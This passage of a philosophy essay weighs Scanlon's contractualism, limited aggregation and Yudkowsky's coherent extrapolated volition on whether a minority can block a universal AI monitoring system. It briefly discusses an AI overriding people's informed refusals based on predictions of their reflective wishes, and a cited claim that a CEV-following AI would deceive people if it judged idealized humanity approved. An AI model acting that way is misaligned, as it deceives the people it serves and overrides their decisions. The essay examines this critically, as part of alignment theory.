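Zhang appeals to equal consideration to explain why numbers count among the remaining claims. If the lifeguard saves Anna and lets Ben and Clara drown, she treats Anna's life as important enough to give up two others. Ben can ask why she would not give up even one life to save him. This is his own complaint, and it gets stronger as the group on his rock grows. Scanlon disagrees that it gets stronger. He thinks leaving a larger group to die is a greater wrong only because the rescuer wrongs more people.

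A defender of flipping a coin could reply that a lifeguard who goes to Anna's rock because of the flip has not decided that Anna's life is worth two others. Zhang answers that once we have stronger reason to save one group, we should save it, just as we would not hold a lottery between one person's life and another's arm. But Taurek disputes that there is stronger reason to save Ben and Clara. Zhang explains well why each person in the larger group can complain, but the explanation is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that two deaths are worse than one.

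### What happens when more people join both sides

Limited aggregation can give strange results when several sizes of claim are present at once. Zhang discusses an objection by Patrick Tomlin that uses major, moderate and minor harms. Moderate harms are relevant to major ones, and minor harms are relevant to moderate ones, but minor harms are not relevant to major ones. We can prevent the harms in only one of two groups:

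| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| To begin with | 1 major harm | 10 moderate harms |
| Then we add | 1 minor harm | 1 million minor harms |

Suppose that Group B's ten moderate harms only just outweigh Group A's one major harm, so that a single further relevant claim in Group A would reverse the result. Under Voorhoeve's rule, we first choose Group B. We then add a million minor harms to Group B and one to Group A. The million are irrelevant because they compete with a major harm. The one in Group A competes only with moderate harms, so it counts, and it reverses the result. Group B loses even though we added far more people to it than to Group A, all with the same kind of claim.

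Zhang avoids this by asking whether anything can offset the strongest claim and dealing with the weakest claims first. One minor harm in Group B offsets the minor harm in Group A. The remaining 999,999 minor harms cannot count against the major harm, so we set them aside. The ten moderate harms still outweigh the major one, so we choose Group B both times.

Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation faces a dilemma whatever its details. In his example, Group A faces one major harm and Group B faces a million minor harms. The minor harms are irrelevant to the major one, so we should save Group A. Fifteen moderate harms are then added to each group. Tomlin's objection seems to show that equal additions should not change our choice, so we should still save Group A. But suppose fifteen moderate harms outweigh a major one, and a million minor harms outweigh fifteen moderate ones. Relevant harms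 in Group B then outweigh both the major harm and the moderate harms in Group A, so it seems that we should switch to Group B.

Zhang accepts the switch. Before the additions, the million people had no claim that could count. Afterwards they can object if nobody weighs their claims against the fifteen moderate ones in Group A, so the additions change more than the numbers. His reply is coherent, but it should worry anyone who relies on relevance for protection. The person facing the major harm had fifteen allies whose claims would have offset the fifteen moderate claims against her. The million people's claims are too slight to count against her directly, but they outweigh her allies' claims, and so she loses.

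### Monitoring with more at stake

If a beneficiary's gain of 1 from monitoring is as minor compared with an objector's loss of 100 as a headache is compared with a death, the gain is irrelevant, and the revised view protects the objectors as firmly as the bilateral test did. It seems natural to judge the gains irrelevant if they are shorter queues and slightly lower prices.

Now suppose monitoring detects illness so much earlier that each of the 7.992 billion beneficiaries gains 30. The strict bilateral test still protects the objectors, because 30 is less than 100. The revised view probably does not, because such gains are much harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

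If ten stakes of 30 counterbalance one stake of 100, then 80 million beneficiaries counterbalance the 8 million objectors. This rate is more favorable to the objectors than simple addition, by which four stakes of 30 already outweigh one of 100. About 7.912 billion beneficiaries remain, and nothing offsets their reasons. An objector still has a grave reason to reject monitoring, but it is no longer sufficient.

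The result hardly depends on the assumed rate. There are 999 beneficiaries for every objector, so the objectors lose unless it takes at least 999 stakes of 30 to counterbalance one of 100. If it took ten, the objectors would have to make up at least one eleventh of the population to avoid losing. Whether a small minority in a very large population prevails therefore depends almost entirely on whether the majority's claims are relevant at all.

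The designer also cannot settle this by looking at the average gain. Suppose 70 million people would gain 30 each from early diagnosis and everyone else would gain only 1. If the gains of 1 are irrelevant, the 70 million can counterbalance 7 million objectors, but the claims of another million objectors are not offset. The objectors can then reasonably reject monitoring, though not if another 20 million people turn out to need early diagnosis.

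Scanlon's remarks about the television company suggest that the designer should also ask what the gains are and what the system owes the people who would receive them. An earlier diagnosis and cheaper groceries might be worth as much to someone over a lifetime, but only the diagnosis might count against another person's loss of privacy. Scanlon gives no rule for telling such gains apart.

### Permitted or required

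If the objectors can no longer reject monitoring, the designer may introduce it, but it is less clear whether the designer *must*. Scanlon does not work through a case in which many people with lesser claims oppose a few with more serious ones, so any answer is an inference from what he says about the swimmers.

Monitoring is required only if a beneficiary could reasonably reject a principle that lets the designer leave things as they are. He would gain 30, while eight million people would each lose 100, and he cannot add other beneficiaries' gains to his own. W could not combine reasons either, but she won because her companions' reasons reduced what counted against her objection. If the same step is available here, the reasons of 80 million other beneficiaries counterbalance those of all the objectors, and nothing counts against the beneficiary's own gain of 30. Monitoring would then be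 required, and a designer who protected the minority would wrong nearly 8 billion people.

In a note that points the other way, Scanlon writes that even when several lesser reasons together count the same as one stronger reason, only the stronger one can be a reason for rejecting a principle. Taken literally, this would mean that a beneficiary can never reject the prohibition on monitoring, so the designer would be free to choose either policy. But Scanlon's ground is that no single person has the combined lesser reasons, and the beneficiary is objecting only on the basis of his own 30. Once we have accepted a rate of exchange, it is hard to see why his companions should not help him as W's companions helped her.

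The inference that monitoring is required therefore seems somewhat better supported, though Scanlon limits his argument to cases in which everyone has the same at stake and might resist extending it. Whether monitoring is required matters a great deal to the objectors, because a sympathetic designer could still decide to spare them if it is only permitted. If it is required, they could at most ask the designer to look for a less burdensome way to provide the same benefits, since they could still reasonably reject a principle that allowed monitoring without such a search.

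## How extrapolated volition treats a dissenting minority

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI counts an objector to monitoring according to what it predicts she would want on reflection. She does not have to show that she has sufficient reason to reject monitoring. Yudkowsky called CEV an *initial dynamic*, meaning the first procedure the programmers set running. It can rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favour that. An objector therefore has to worry about both how the AI counts her at the start and what the procedure might become.

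### From a decision to a volition

Yudkowsky imagined the AI modelling each person's mind in as much detail as it needed, then predicting approximately how her views would change if she gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or had fifty more years to grow up.

Yudkowsky listed four kinds of change, including "knew more" and "thought faster". "Knew more" covers mistakes of fact, such as Fred's guess about the diamond. "Thought faster" covers poor reasoning, as when someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a much simpler way after another week's thought.

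"Were more the people we wished we were" covers desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would then leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Finally, "had grown up farther together" covers the influence people would have on one another, since nobody forms their views in isolation.

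The AI also needs to estimate how reliable its predictions are. Yudkowsky proposed three measures, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace. Two of them are *spread* and *muddle*. Spread is unpredictability. If the AI cannot tell whether a young man from one of the objecting communities would stay in it or leave, his volition on monitoring has a lot of spread. Muddle is self-contradiction. A man who refuses monitoring but would be furious if the system then missed his heart disease has a muddled objection.

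*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

### Making it easier to say no

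Yudkowsky defined *coherence* as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that have little muddle or spread, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises as more people agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, although muddled opposition lowers it less.

Extrapolated volition differs from a majority vote because strength of feeling counts. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference among 10 percent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one among 60 percent. If we multiply strength by numbers, each person in the smaller group would have to feel more than six times as strongly as each person in the larger group, after any discount for muddle. That difference doesn't seem unusual between people who would lose their homes under a policy and people who would find it slightly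 convenient.

Yudkowsky used *influence* to mean what the AI does to bring about the goals on which people's volitions cohere. The AI needs relatively little agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures, but much more to steer humanity into a narrow range. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no".

Yudkowsky illustrates this with cheesecake. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake very highly, for reasons we can't understand. This may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where humanity's choice is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. If the predictions are too chaotic, a young AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

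An AI that followed these rules would be cautious about changing the world and fairly easy to stop, which suits most dissenters. The rules would particularly help people who object to monitoring, because a world where one system records everyone's movements, purchases and health is a narrow target. A supporter could reply that monitoring also prevents things, such as undetected illness, but it still looks more like steering than blocking because the world could go many ways without it.

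The protection is still a matter of degree. A large enough majority with strong enough wishes could outweigh any objection, however grave.

### The rules become optional

Later in the same document, Yudkowsky withdrew these rules from the first procedure. He said he had confused the question of how the AI should start with the question of what would make the world a "Nice Place to Live" afterwards. He left the original passages in to show that he was still working on the problem.

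He now worried about inertia. If the first procedure required compromise, people would need a compromise to remove that requirement, and the programmers' initial choices might become almost impossible to change. He therefore thought that a sufficiently strong win might have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. He wanted compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for making rules. The rules about coherence and influence became "auxiliary dynamics", features that a later world might adopt. They could appear at the start only if they didn't slow the procedure down or require unrealistic unanimity.

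He argued that auxiliary dynamics in general should stay out of the first procedure because they add complexity, are only guesses, and are harder to remove later than to add.

Being unable to block changes in the first round is a serious loss for a minority, because that round can decide the rules for every later one. If blocking rules apply only after a majority has chosen them, they protect only the people the majority wants to protect. But Yudkowsky worries that a small group able to block every change could also preserve the programmers' mistakes, including ones that hurt minorities the programmers had never thought about. His worry is reasonable, but it does not explain why the objectors should accept the risk.

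### Eighty percent against twenty

Yudkowsky described a case in which only 20 percent of people care about kindness, or would come to care after extrapolation. The other 80 percent might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The 80 percent would lose nothing by this. They might also rewrite the procedure to include only themselves, disenfranchise the other 20 percent, or make sure that those people grew up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

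He chose not to design around it, because extra conditions would add complexity and chances of error, and might exclude something that made more sense than the programmers realised. For similar reasons he declined to write in a list of rights. He relied instead on the possibility that someone, perhaps an appointed "Last Judge", could switch the AI off before it acted.

Yudkowsky could instead have proposed giving each person their own extrapolated wish, without combining the wishes. His main objection was that this choice can't be undone. Humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one if people's volitions favoured that, but individual volitions would have no way to rewrite the rules for how they interact. Extrapolating each mind separately might also harm people who cannot speak for themselves. A six-month-old baby doesn't want to become an adult human, so extrapolating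 the baby's wishes alone might produce something its parents would find horrifying.

He applied the argument to himself as well. He admitted that he might turn out to belong to a 5 percent minority whose views develop into pure libertarianism, and so might have thrown away his one chance to free humanity. Accepting that risk is to his credit, but the people who object to monitoring have not agreed to take the same gamble.

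According to *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), the underlying problem is that CEV is "volitional all the way down". An AI following it would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of some benevolent deception. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even extrapolated wishes could not override. A persecuted minority would want a similar floor, but this one would not guarantee its protection, because honest and competent officials can also carry out a harsh rule.

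Arbital has a version of the problem in which 90 percent of people are "selfish bastards", and offers a partial answer. The AI would first work out everyone's combined volition and submit it to a yes-or-no vote by the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of anybody's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If they rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. This would protect a minority that the contributors cared about. The communities that object to monitoring would probably have contributed nothing, so they would depend on the contributors' goodwill.

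### Monitoring by strength and numbers

Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining people's wishes, so any calculation has to assume one. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a thread on the forum LessWrong, commenters discussed adding up people's utilities and brought up a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently under uncertainty, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Harsanyi proved that the group's preferences must then be a weighted sum of individual preferences. The theorem doesn't determine each person's weight, but if everyone counts equally, the natural version multiplies the strength of a preference by the number of people who hold it.

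Suppose also that extrapolation leaves everyone's view of monitoring unchanged and that people want or oppose it in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. The weights then equal the totals in the original example, 7.992 billion in favour and 0.8 billion against, so monitoring wins by about ten to one. The minority could block it only if a "no" counted about ten times as much as a "yes" of the same strength.

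The multiple changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Weight in favour | Weight against | How many times a "no" must count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as it stands | 7.992 billion | 0.8 billion | about 10 |
| Muddle halves the strength of the "yes" | 3.996 billion | 0.8 billion | about 5 |
| Muddle halves the strength of the "no" | 7.992 billion | 0.4 billion | about 20 |
| Each beneficiary gains 30 instead of 1 | 239.76 billion | 0.8 billion | about 300 |

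Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, but he did not say how much easier. Counting opposition ten times as heavily as support seems defensible for something as drastic as permanently observing everybody. Counting it three hundred times as heavily is much harder to defend, because any group larger than about a third of one percent of humanity could then block anything that everybody else wanted equally strongly.

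Monitoring would fail Scanlon's bilateral test in every row, and on his 2025 view the gains of 1 would probably be irrelevant. CEV has no relevance condition, so shorter queues count in favour of monitoring if people would still want them on reflection. Whether the objectors are protected then depends on a multiplier that nobody has specified.

### Objections that disappear before the count

The calculation so far assumes that the objectors would still object after extrapolation, but they might not. Suppose the AI predicts that 6 million of them would want monitoring as much as everyone else does if they knew how the system worked and had thought about it long enough. Only 2 million people would then oppose it, with a weight of 0.2 billion, and a "no" would have to count about forty times as much as a "yes". If all 8 million would change their minds, the calculation would include no opposition,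 even though they were all still protesting.

If a woman refuses monitoring because she wrongly believes that her neighbours could read her medical records, correcting the mistake seems to help her. It is less clear that extrapolation helps her when it assumes she had "grown up farther together" with the rest of humanity, because her way of life may depend on staying separate. A version of her who had spent decades in close contact with outsiders might happily accept monitoring, but that version would already have lost what she is trying to protect.

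Yudkowsky replies that the AI should extrapolate people only as they would wish, so if she would not want the AI to reason away her attachment to her community, it should leave the attachment in place. This would help someone who was clear about what she wanted the AI to leave alone. But the AI would still have to predict which of her desires she would want it to count, and she could not correct the prediction.

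Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and we should not believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. By this standard, an informed refusal from the woman who objects to monitoring would be final.

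He defends the rule on the grounds that people are bad at predicting what others would want and too inclined to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". An AI might have neither fault, and he says that different precautions apply to it. A person's immediate decision would still carry some weight in her extrapolated volition, but it could be outweighed if her future self would predictably be horrified by it.

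Whether this is acceptable depends on why Fred's refusal is decisive. A good enough predictor could overrule him if his refusal is decisive because it is the best available evidence of what he wants, but not if it is decisive because the decision is his to make, however accurate the predictor is. Scanlon is closer to the second view, since he counts a person's wish to decide for herself as one of her reasons. Yudkowsky's two reasons fit the first view better, though his remark about the politician suggests that he was also drawn to the second.

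Someone who disagreed with the result might not get an explanation. Yudkowsky speculated that complete silence might be an appropriate response, because he feared that an AI that argued with people would lead them to consult their extrapolated volitions when they should be working out their own philosophy. He also denied that CEV had any moral authority, so a dissenter need not change her opinion to match it. A contractualist would still find such silence odd, because contractualists think we owe people a justification for what we do to them.

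*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes the broader criticism that CEV treats humanity's moral disagreements as the result of misunderstanding, too little thinking, or impulses that our best selves would reject. In the paper's view, people have the morality of their own culture, and there is no reason to expect these moralities to converge.

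Yudkowsky gave nearly the same list of reasons why disagreements might shrink. He also expected kind wishes to reinforce one another and hatreds to cancel out, as when two groups wish each other harm. But he did not claim that agreement was certain, and he accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing in particular. The criticism therefore applies more to his hopes than to the procedure. It is still relevant to monitoring, because people can object to monitoring without hating anybody or being wrong about any fact.

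Extrapolation could also help the objectors. Suppose one beneficiary in ten would, on reflection, find constant observation degrading and oppose it with a strength of 10. About 799 million people would then add 7.992 billion to the weight against monitoring, bringing it to about 8.79 billion, compared with 7.19 billion in favour. The objectors would win even if a "no" got no extra weight. Their prospects may depend more on predictions of what the majority would want on reflection than on anything the objectors say.

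### How much agreement is enough

CEV does not specify how much consensus the AI should require, and one participant in online discussions of the proposal described the choice as a dilemma. If the AI requires too much consensus, a small "deathist" minority, who believe that death is good for people, could prevent it from making anyone immortal. If it requires too little, 99 percent of people might agree to kill the other 1 percent for fun and profit, and the AI would allow it. CEV cannot choose the right level itself, because the AI needs some level before it can run CEV for the first time. The procedure might adjust the level later, but the change could be disastrous.

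Counting strength of feeling eases one side of this dilemma. If each of the 99 percent would gain 1 unit from the killing and each victim would lose 1,000, the victims' combined loss is about ten times the killers' gain, so CEV would reject the killing even if a "no" has no extra weight. But it also helps the deathists. They may care intensely about whether other people live for ever, and CEV counts such convictions as well as wishes about one's own life.

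Another participant expected most people to agree on non-interference, so that those who wanted immortality could have it and the deathists could refuse it. The reply was that many people today want to convert others by force or keep women and minorities subjugated, and that knowing more might not change this. Both sides were guessing what extrapolation would produce, which is a weakness in any argument that relies on it.

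The participants also argued about what the AI should do when people disagree. One thought it should leave them alone. Another objected that the AI would then stand by if 80 percent of people wanted to kill the other 20 percent for their resources, because there would be no consensus for stopping them. Requiring a high level of consensus before the AI acts therefore protects a minority from the AI but not from other people. This limitation matters less for monitoring, where the AI itself is the threat.

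Neither Yudkowsky's original document nor Arbital's later account sets a threshold for agreement. Yudkowsky comes closest when he answers a question about what happens if the AI cannot model people without simulating them in such detail that the simulations become people. He said the AI might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of the population would agree on some proposition, and that this "might suffice" for writing the next version of the procedure. His point was that the AI could manage without a perfect model of anyone, so it would be unfair to read this as a rule that 80 percent is enough. Still, the dissenters in his example would number about 1.6 billion people today, two hundred times as many as the objectors to monitoring. Arbital refers in one place to what "most" people would want and in another to what they would all predictably agree on. A small minority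 could be overridden under the first standard but not under the second.

Arbital suggests a way to combine people's wishes, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagined a parliament in which delegates represent different moral theories, and each can spend much of its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. In CEV, the delegates would represent people instead. In Arbital's example, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, because few other people would care much about being cruel.

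This could help the objectors a good deal. Suppose everyone has the same total influence and the objectors use all of theirs to stop monitoring. The beneficiaries outnumber them 999 to one, so the objectors win if the average beneficiary would use less than 1/999 of his influence to get monitoring. People might well use that little to get shorter queues. But the objectors would then have no influence left for any other decision.

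Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that the parliament has a dangerous flaw. Delegates have to bargain as if a random draw would settle the vote, though it never does. If a few fanatics want everybody else to suffer as much as possible, the other delegates have to treat this outcome as having a small chance of happening. To remove that chance, they would agree to a lesser punishment for nearly everyone, which could still be horrific if the AI could think of something far worse.

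Yudkowsky accepted the point in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. He supposed that 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, a random draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to the rest of humanity, so they would give up everything they hoped for to avoid it. He concluded that delegates should not bargain from this starting point, but he did not propose a replacement in the note.

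Without the random draw, Cederborg points out, any solid majority, however narrow, could do anything it liked to everyone else. He thinks the problem is that no individual has meaningful influence over which wishes about her the AI adopts. He proposes that the AI ignore any wish about a person unless the wish expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI taking it into account.

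If the wish to monitor everyone counts as a wish about each person monitored, this rule would give every objector something close to a veto, which is more than Scanlon gives them. It would also make it hard to adopt any policy that burdens anybody, unless we interpret "about" quite narrowly. The exception for well-being also leaves a gap, since the rule could still count someone's wish to monitor the objectors for the sake of the objectors' health.

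*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) defines blocking power much more precisely than CEV does. It studies when a society should count as consenting to an option, including guardrails on autonomous systems. It adapts the economist Hervé Moulin's idea of letting groups block options roughly in proportion to their size, but makes a minority's power to block an option also depend on how many people approve of that option. The rule therefore falls somewhere between proportional protection for minorities and majority support. The objectors to monitoring are one person in a thousand and everyone else approves, so they could presumably block very little under such a rule.

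## Which objectors the restriction protects

So far, all 8 million objectors to monitoring have had the same amount to lose, but real dissenters would differ a great deal. The individualist restriction protects people according to the burden they would bear, and some dissenters may not bear any.

Three hypothetical people oppose the monitoring system. Ruth belongs to a secluded religious community that could not survive constant observation. Tomas lives in a city and does not mind being watched, but the system needs relay masts on a distant mountain that he holds sacred. He has never been there and never will. Karl heads a large household and decides whom his adult relatives may meet and how they spend their money. He would lose this control because the system would register every adult separately and report coercion.

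### Reasons that come with a position

Scanlon requires objections to rest on general reasons, which he calls generic reasons. These come with the positions people would occupy under a principle, such as that of a patient or a member of a secluded community. *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) quotes his 1998 book, which describes them as reasons "that we can see that people have in virtue of their situation", including their aims, abilities and living conditions. Generic reasons are not averaged over the people in a position, so a position can carry a reason for complaint even if only a few of those people have grounds to complain.

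This helps Ruth, because her wish to live in seclusion is one of the aims that define her position. Her sister, who faces the same loss but has never spoken against monitoring, has an equally strong reason to reject it.

Generic reasons also cover people whom a particular intrusion does not harm. *Generic Moral Grounding* describes someone who secretly reads a stranger's teenage diary and finds only notes about the weather. The reader does not know who wrote the diary, but has still invaded the writer's privacy. A man whose monitoring records show only that he buys bread and takes the bus could also complain that his privacy was invaded.

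It is harder to explain how a reason that exists in some cases can support a principle that covers all of them. If most days in Philadelphia are sunny, it doesn't follow that every day is. The paper therefore replaces generic reasons with *generic interests*, which everyone in a position has because of what people in that position typically care about. A person can have such an interest without caring about the matter, as the owner of the dull diary has an interest in deciding who reads it even if she never thinks about it.

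This explains the diary better, but it could be worse for dissenters. If nearly everyone had stopped minding observation, monitored people would no longer typically care about it, and the few who still minded might lose their protection. Scanlon's version seems safer for them because he does not require a reason to be common.

Scanlon and *Generic Moral Grounding* also disagree about a mother who promises her daughter a sewing machine. The daughter does not want one but says nothing, to spare her mother's feelings. Scanlon thought that if the mother learned this from someone else, the daughter could no longer insist on the gift. The paper replies that the informant might be wrong, and that the daughter might have changed her mind or have some other reason for wanting the promise kept. On this view, only the daughter can release her mother. An AI that predicts Ruth would drop her objection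 on reflection is like the informant, and even a confident prediction would not amount to Ruth's consent.

### An objector with nothing to lose

Tomas would lose nothing material, but that alone does not rule out his objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive as long as 90 percent of people keep off it. One rule keeps everybody off, while another exempts only a privileged racial minority. People outside the minority can't walk on the lawn under either rule, but like the tenants picked by race, they can object to how the exemption treats *them*.

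Tomas has no complaint of this kind. Building the masts does not insult him or single him out, and he objects only because of what they would do to the mountain. Scanlon distinguishes between what benefits a person and what the person has reason to want. A person may have strong reason to want a distant famine to end, although it does not affect their life. Tomas's reason for wanting to protect the mountain is similarly impersonal, so Scanlon's test leaves it out.

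Scanlon's view allows the mountain to have value. In his 1998 book he grants that people may be right to think we have reason, apart from anybody's interests, not to flood the Grand Canyon or destroy the rainforests. He even allows that such destruction could be wrong in a broad sense of the word. The designer might likewise have a good reason to put the masts somewhere other than the mountain, but would not owe this to Tomas, and would not wrong him by building there.

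If the thought of the masts kept Tomas awake at night, he would have a personal reason after all, but its strength would depend on how much sleep he lost, not on how sacred the mountain is. Tomas would probably feel that this misses the point of his objection. A community that worships on the mountain has a much stronger case, because the masts would disrupt its members' lives. Even so, only their lost worship would count under the test, not the desecration, which may be what they mind most.

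Under CEV, Tomas's conviction counts, as the deathists' did, if he would still hold it on reflection. This may be CEV's clearest advantage for dissenters, but it also helps people whose convictions threaten a minority.

Suppose 8 million people hold a yearly festival on the mountain and would each lose 100 units if the AI closed it to visitors. A billion others would never go there but believe, each with a strength of 1, that nobody should set foot on it. Multiplying strength by numbers gives 1 billion for closing the mountain and 0.8 billion for keeping it open. The festival survives only if a wish to prevent the closure counts at least 1.25 times as much as a wish to bring it about. On Scanlon's account, the billion have no objection to set against the festival-goers' loss.

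The ban on impersonal reasons that disappoints Tomas therefore protects Ruth from people who find her religion offensive. This protection is probably the best argument for the ban for a minority with unpopular customs, but the ban is much less attractive to a minority that mainly wants to protect something other than itself.

### What impersonal reasons would do to the protection

Parfit wanted to lift the ban on impersonal reasons. Scanlon had defended it by saying that his theory describes the concern we owe to other individuals, which impersonal reasons by definition do not represent. Parfit replied that this defense works only if "wrong" just means "ruled out by Scanlon's test", which would make the theory uninformative. The theory becomes informative if it holds that acts which fail the test are also blameworthy, or give other people reason for indignation. But a definition cannot show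 that impersonal reasons have no bearing on blame, so Tomas could fairly ask why ruining the mountain is not blameworthy.

Parfit's most persuasive example involves people who do not exist yet. A community can choose an energy policy that is slightly better for its present members but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be born later. Their lives would be worth living, and they would never have existed without the policy, so it is not worse for them. The people who would have lived better under the other policy never exist, so they cannot complain either. If only personal reasons count, nobody can reject the policy. Parfit thinks we can reject it if we may appeal to the fact that it makes things go much worse.

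The test also extends to dissenters who speak up for future generations. They may have nothing to lose themselves, and the people they are worried about may have no complaint of their own.

Parfit thought that admitting impersonal reasons would otherwise make little difference. If a principle imposed a great burden on one person to give small benefits to many others, that person could still appeal to the burden. He added that the person might reasonably reject the principle even if the benefits were so numerous that the outcome would be better overall.

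The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more worrying result for the individual objector. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of contractualism, Kant's ethics and rule consequentialism all support the same principles. Rule consequentialism is the view that we should follow the rules that would make things go best. His argument depends on letting other people object to one person's preferred principle because it fails to maximise everyone's well-being. This leaves her own complaint as strong as before but gives the others a much stronger reply to it.

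In the monitoring example, a beneficiary who could previously cite only his own gain of 1 could now cite the net gain of 7.192 billion. Ruth might still win, as Parfit's remark about small benefits suggests, but only if her loss of 100 is sufficient reason to reject a rule that makes the world better by that amount. The restriction had protected her from this comparison. Letting Tomas object therefore helps her opponents too. How much it helps them depends on the weight of impersonal reasons, which Parfit does not settle in his talk.

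Impersonal reasons could have a smaller role. Parfit mentions, but does not prefer, keeping them out of the test and letting them override its result when things would otherwise go much worse. Ruth would then lose her protection whenever the stakes were high enough. Scanlon mentions a "hybrid" view, which he attributes to the philosopher Véronique Muñoz-Dardé. It holds that in the case of the swimmers on two rocks, neither choice wrongs anyone, so the rescuer should do the most good and save the larger group.

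Extended to other choices, this view would let impersonal reasons decide between options that wrong nobody. If the masts would work equally well on a bare hill nearby, the designer should spare the mountain, and Ruth would lose nothing. This compromise seems sensible, although Tomas's objection would usually fail once the alternative site placed a real burden on somebody.

### The loss of power over other people

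Karl's loss is personal, since monitoring would change his life for the worse. Suppose 2 million heads of household would each feel this loss at 100 units, while 6 million relatives would each gain 20 units from running their own affairs. The total loss would be 200 million units and the total gain 120 million, so a designer who goes by the total would leave Karl in charge. A designer who uses bilateral comparison would do the same, because 100 is more than 20. The rule against adding up complaints therefore does not stop an intolerant objector who feels strongly enough.

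A contractualist has to argue that Karl's reason is weaker than the 100 units would indicate. The two arguments for discounting his loss are both based on Scanlon's discussion of organ donation.

If Karl's principle applied to everybody, people with strong enough wishes could run other people's lives, and someone even more determined than Karl could run his. He would gain power over his relatives but lose the assurance that nobody could take the same power over him.

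The other argument concerns the difference between choosing for oneself and making a rule for everyone. If each adult may decide whom to meet, Karl's relatives can still choose to follow his advice, but if Karl decides for them, they lose the option of ignoring it, which they have good reason to want.

These arguments are convincing, but they require judgement about how much a loss matters, and the designer must not assume the conclusion in making that judgement. The designer can't just say that dominating one's family is wrong, because the test is supposed to settle that. The reason has to come from what it is like to live under someone else's control, and from how little need anyone has to control other adults.

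Karl could also describe himself as a father responsible for his family's souls, in a tradition that will die out if the young can leave. He would then sound very much like Ruth, and some leaders of her community may really be in his position. The designer would have to separate their loss of seclusion from their loss of power over others. If 70 of a leader's 100 units of loss came from lost power and counted for nothing, the remaining 30 would still outweigh a gain of 1 on the bilateral test. If the stakes were closer, this division could decide the case, and generic reasons do not determine how to make it.

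CEV has no rule that discounts wishes for power. Karl's side would win by 200 million to 120 million unless extrapolation changed somebody's mind, which it well might. If his relatives had known more of life outside the household, they might want their freedom much more, and Karl might come to want them to have it. Cederborg's proposal to ignore most wishes about other people would not reliably stop Karl, since he would say he is acting out of concern for his relatives' well-being.

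### Gaus's test by each person's own standards

Gaus gives dissent a much larger role. According to Scanlon, Gaus holds that a principle for some area of life is justifiable only if every citizen has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no principle in that area. Each citizen's reasons depend on their own standards, including their moral views, provided other people can find those standards intelligible. Other people's needs matter only if the citizen cares about them or is affected by what those people are likely to do.

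Gaus explained why he took disagreement seriously in *On the Ins and Outs of Public Reason* (2011), an essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argued that people who reason as well as they can, with the best information available, still disagree about justice. Each is convinced of being right, so conviction cannot give any of them authority over the others. Gaus, who took this point from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, thought people could settle such disputes only by finding rules acceptable to all of them.

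On this test, Tomas's belief about the mountain counts fully. If he would rather have no rule about masts than one that allows them there, nobody can tell him he ought to accept that rule.

Gaus's test protects Ruth less than it seems to, because Gaus compares a rule with having no rule, while Scanlon compares it with the alternatives. If the rule concerns how to supply essential services, Ruth might prefer monitoring to having no rules for supplying medicine or electricity. She could not then block monitoring, even though she would much prefer the services as they are now. Only objectors who would rather have no such rules at all could block it. Gaus's test can therefore give a heavily burdened person less protection than the bilateral test.

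Scanlon's objection to Gaus's test concerns people who need help. Under the test, a requirement to help them fails if even one person does not care about them or thinks they do not deserve help, because it is not justifiable to that person. Gaus regarded the test as a way of respecting everyone, but Scanlon asks what respect it shows to people whose needs go unmet because somebody considers them unworthy. The problem gets worse as the population grows. If only one reasonable person in a million would rather have no duty of aid than a duty to help the undeserving, 8,000 people could still block a worldwide system.

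Gaus's essay appeared fourteen years before Scanlon's paper, so his reply has to come from what he had already written. He could begin by comparing a general duty of aid with having none. A man who thinks some people undeserving may still prefer the duty, because he or his children may need help one day. The man can block it only if he would give up that security too. Gaus also did not count the objections of a person who "just wants to kill, kill, kill" or of a psychopath with no reason to accept any social morality.

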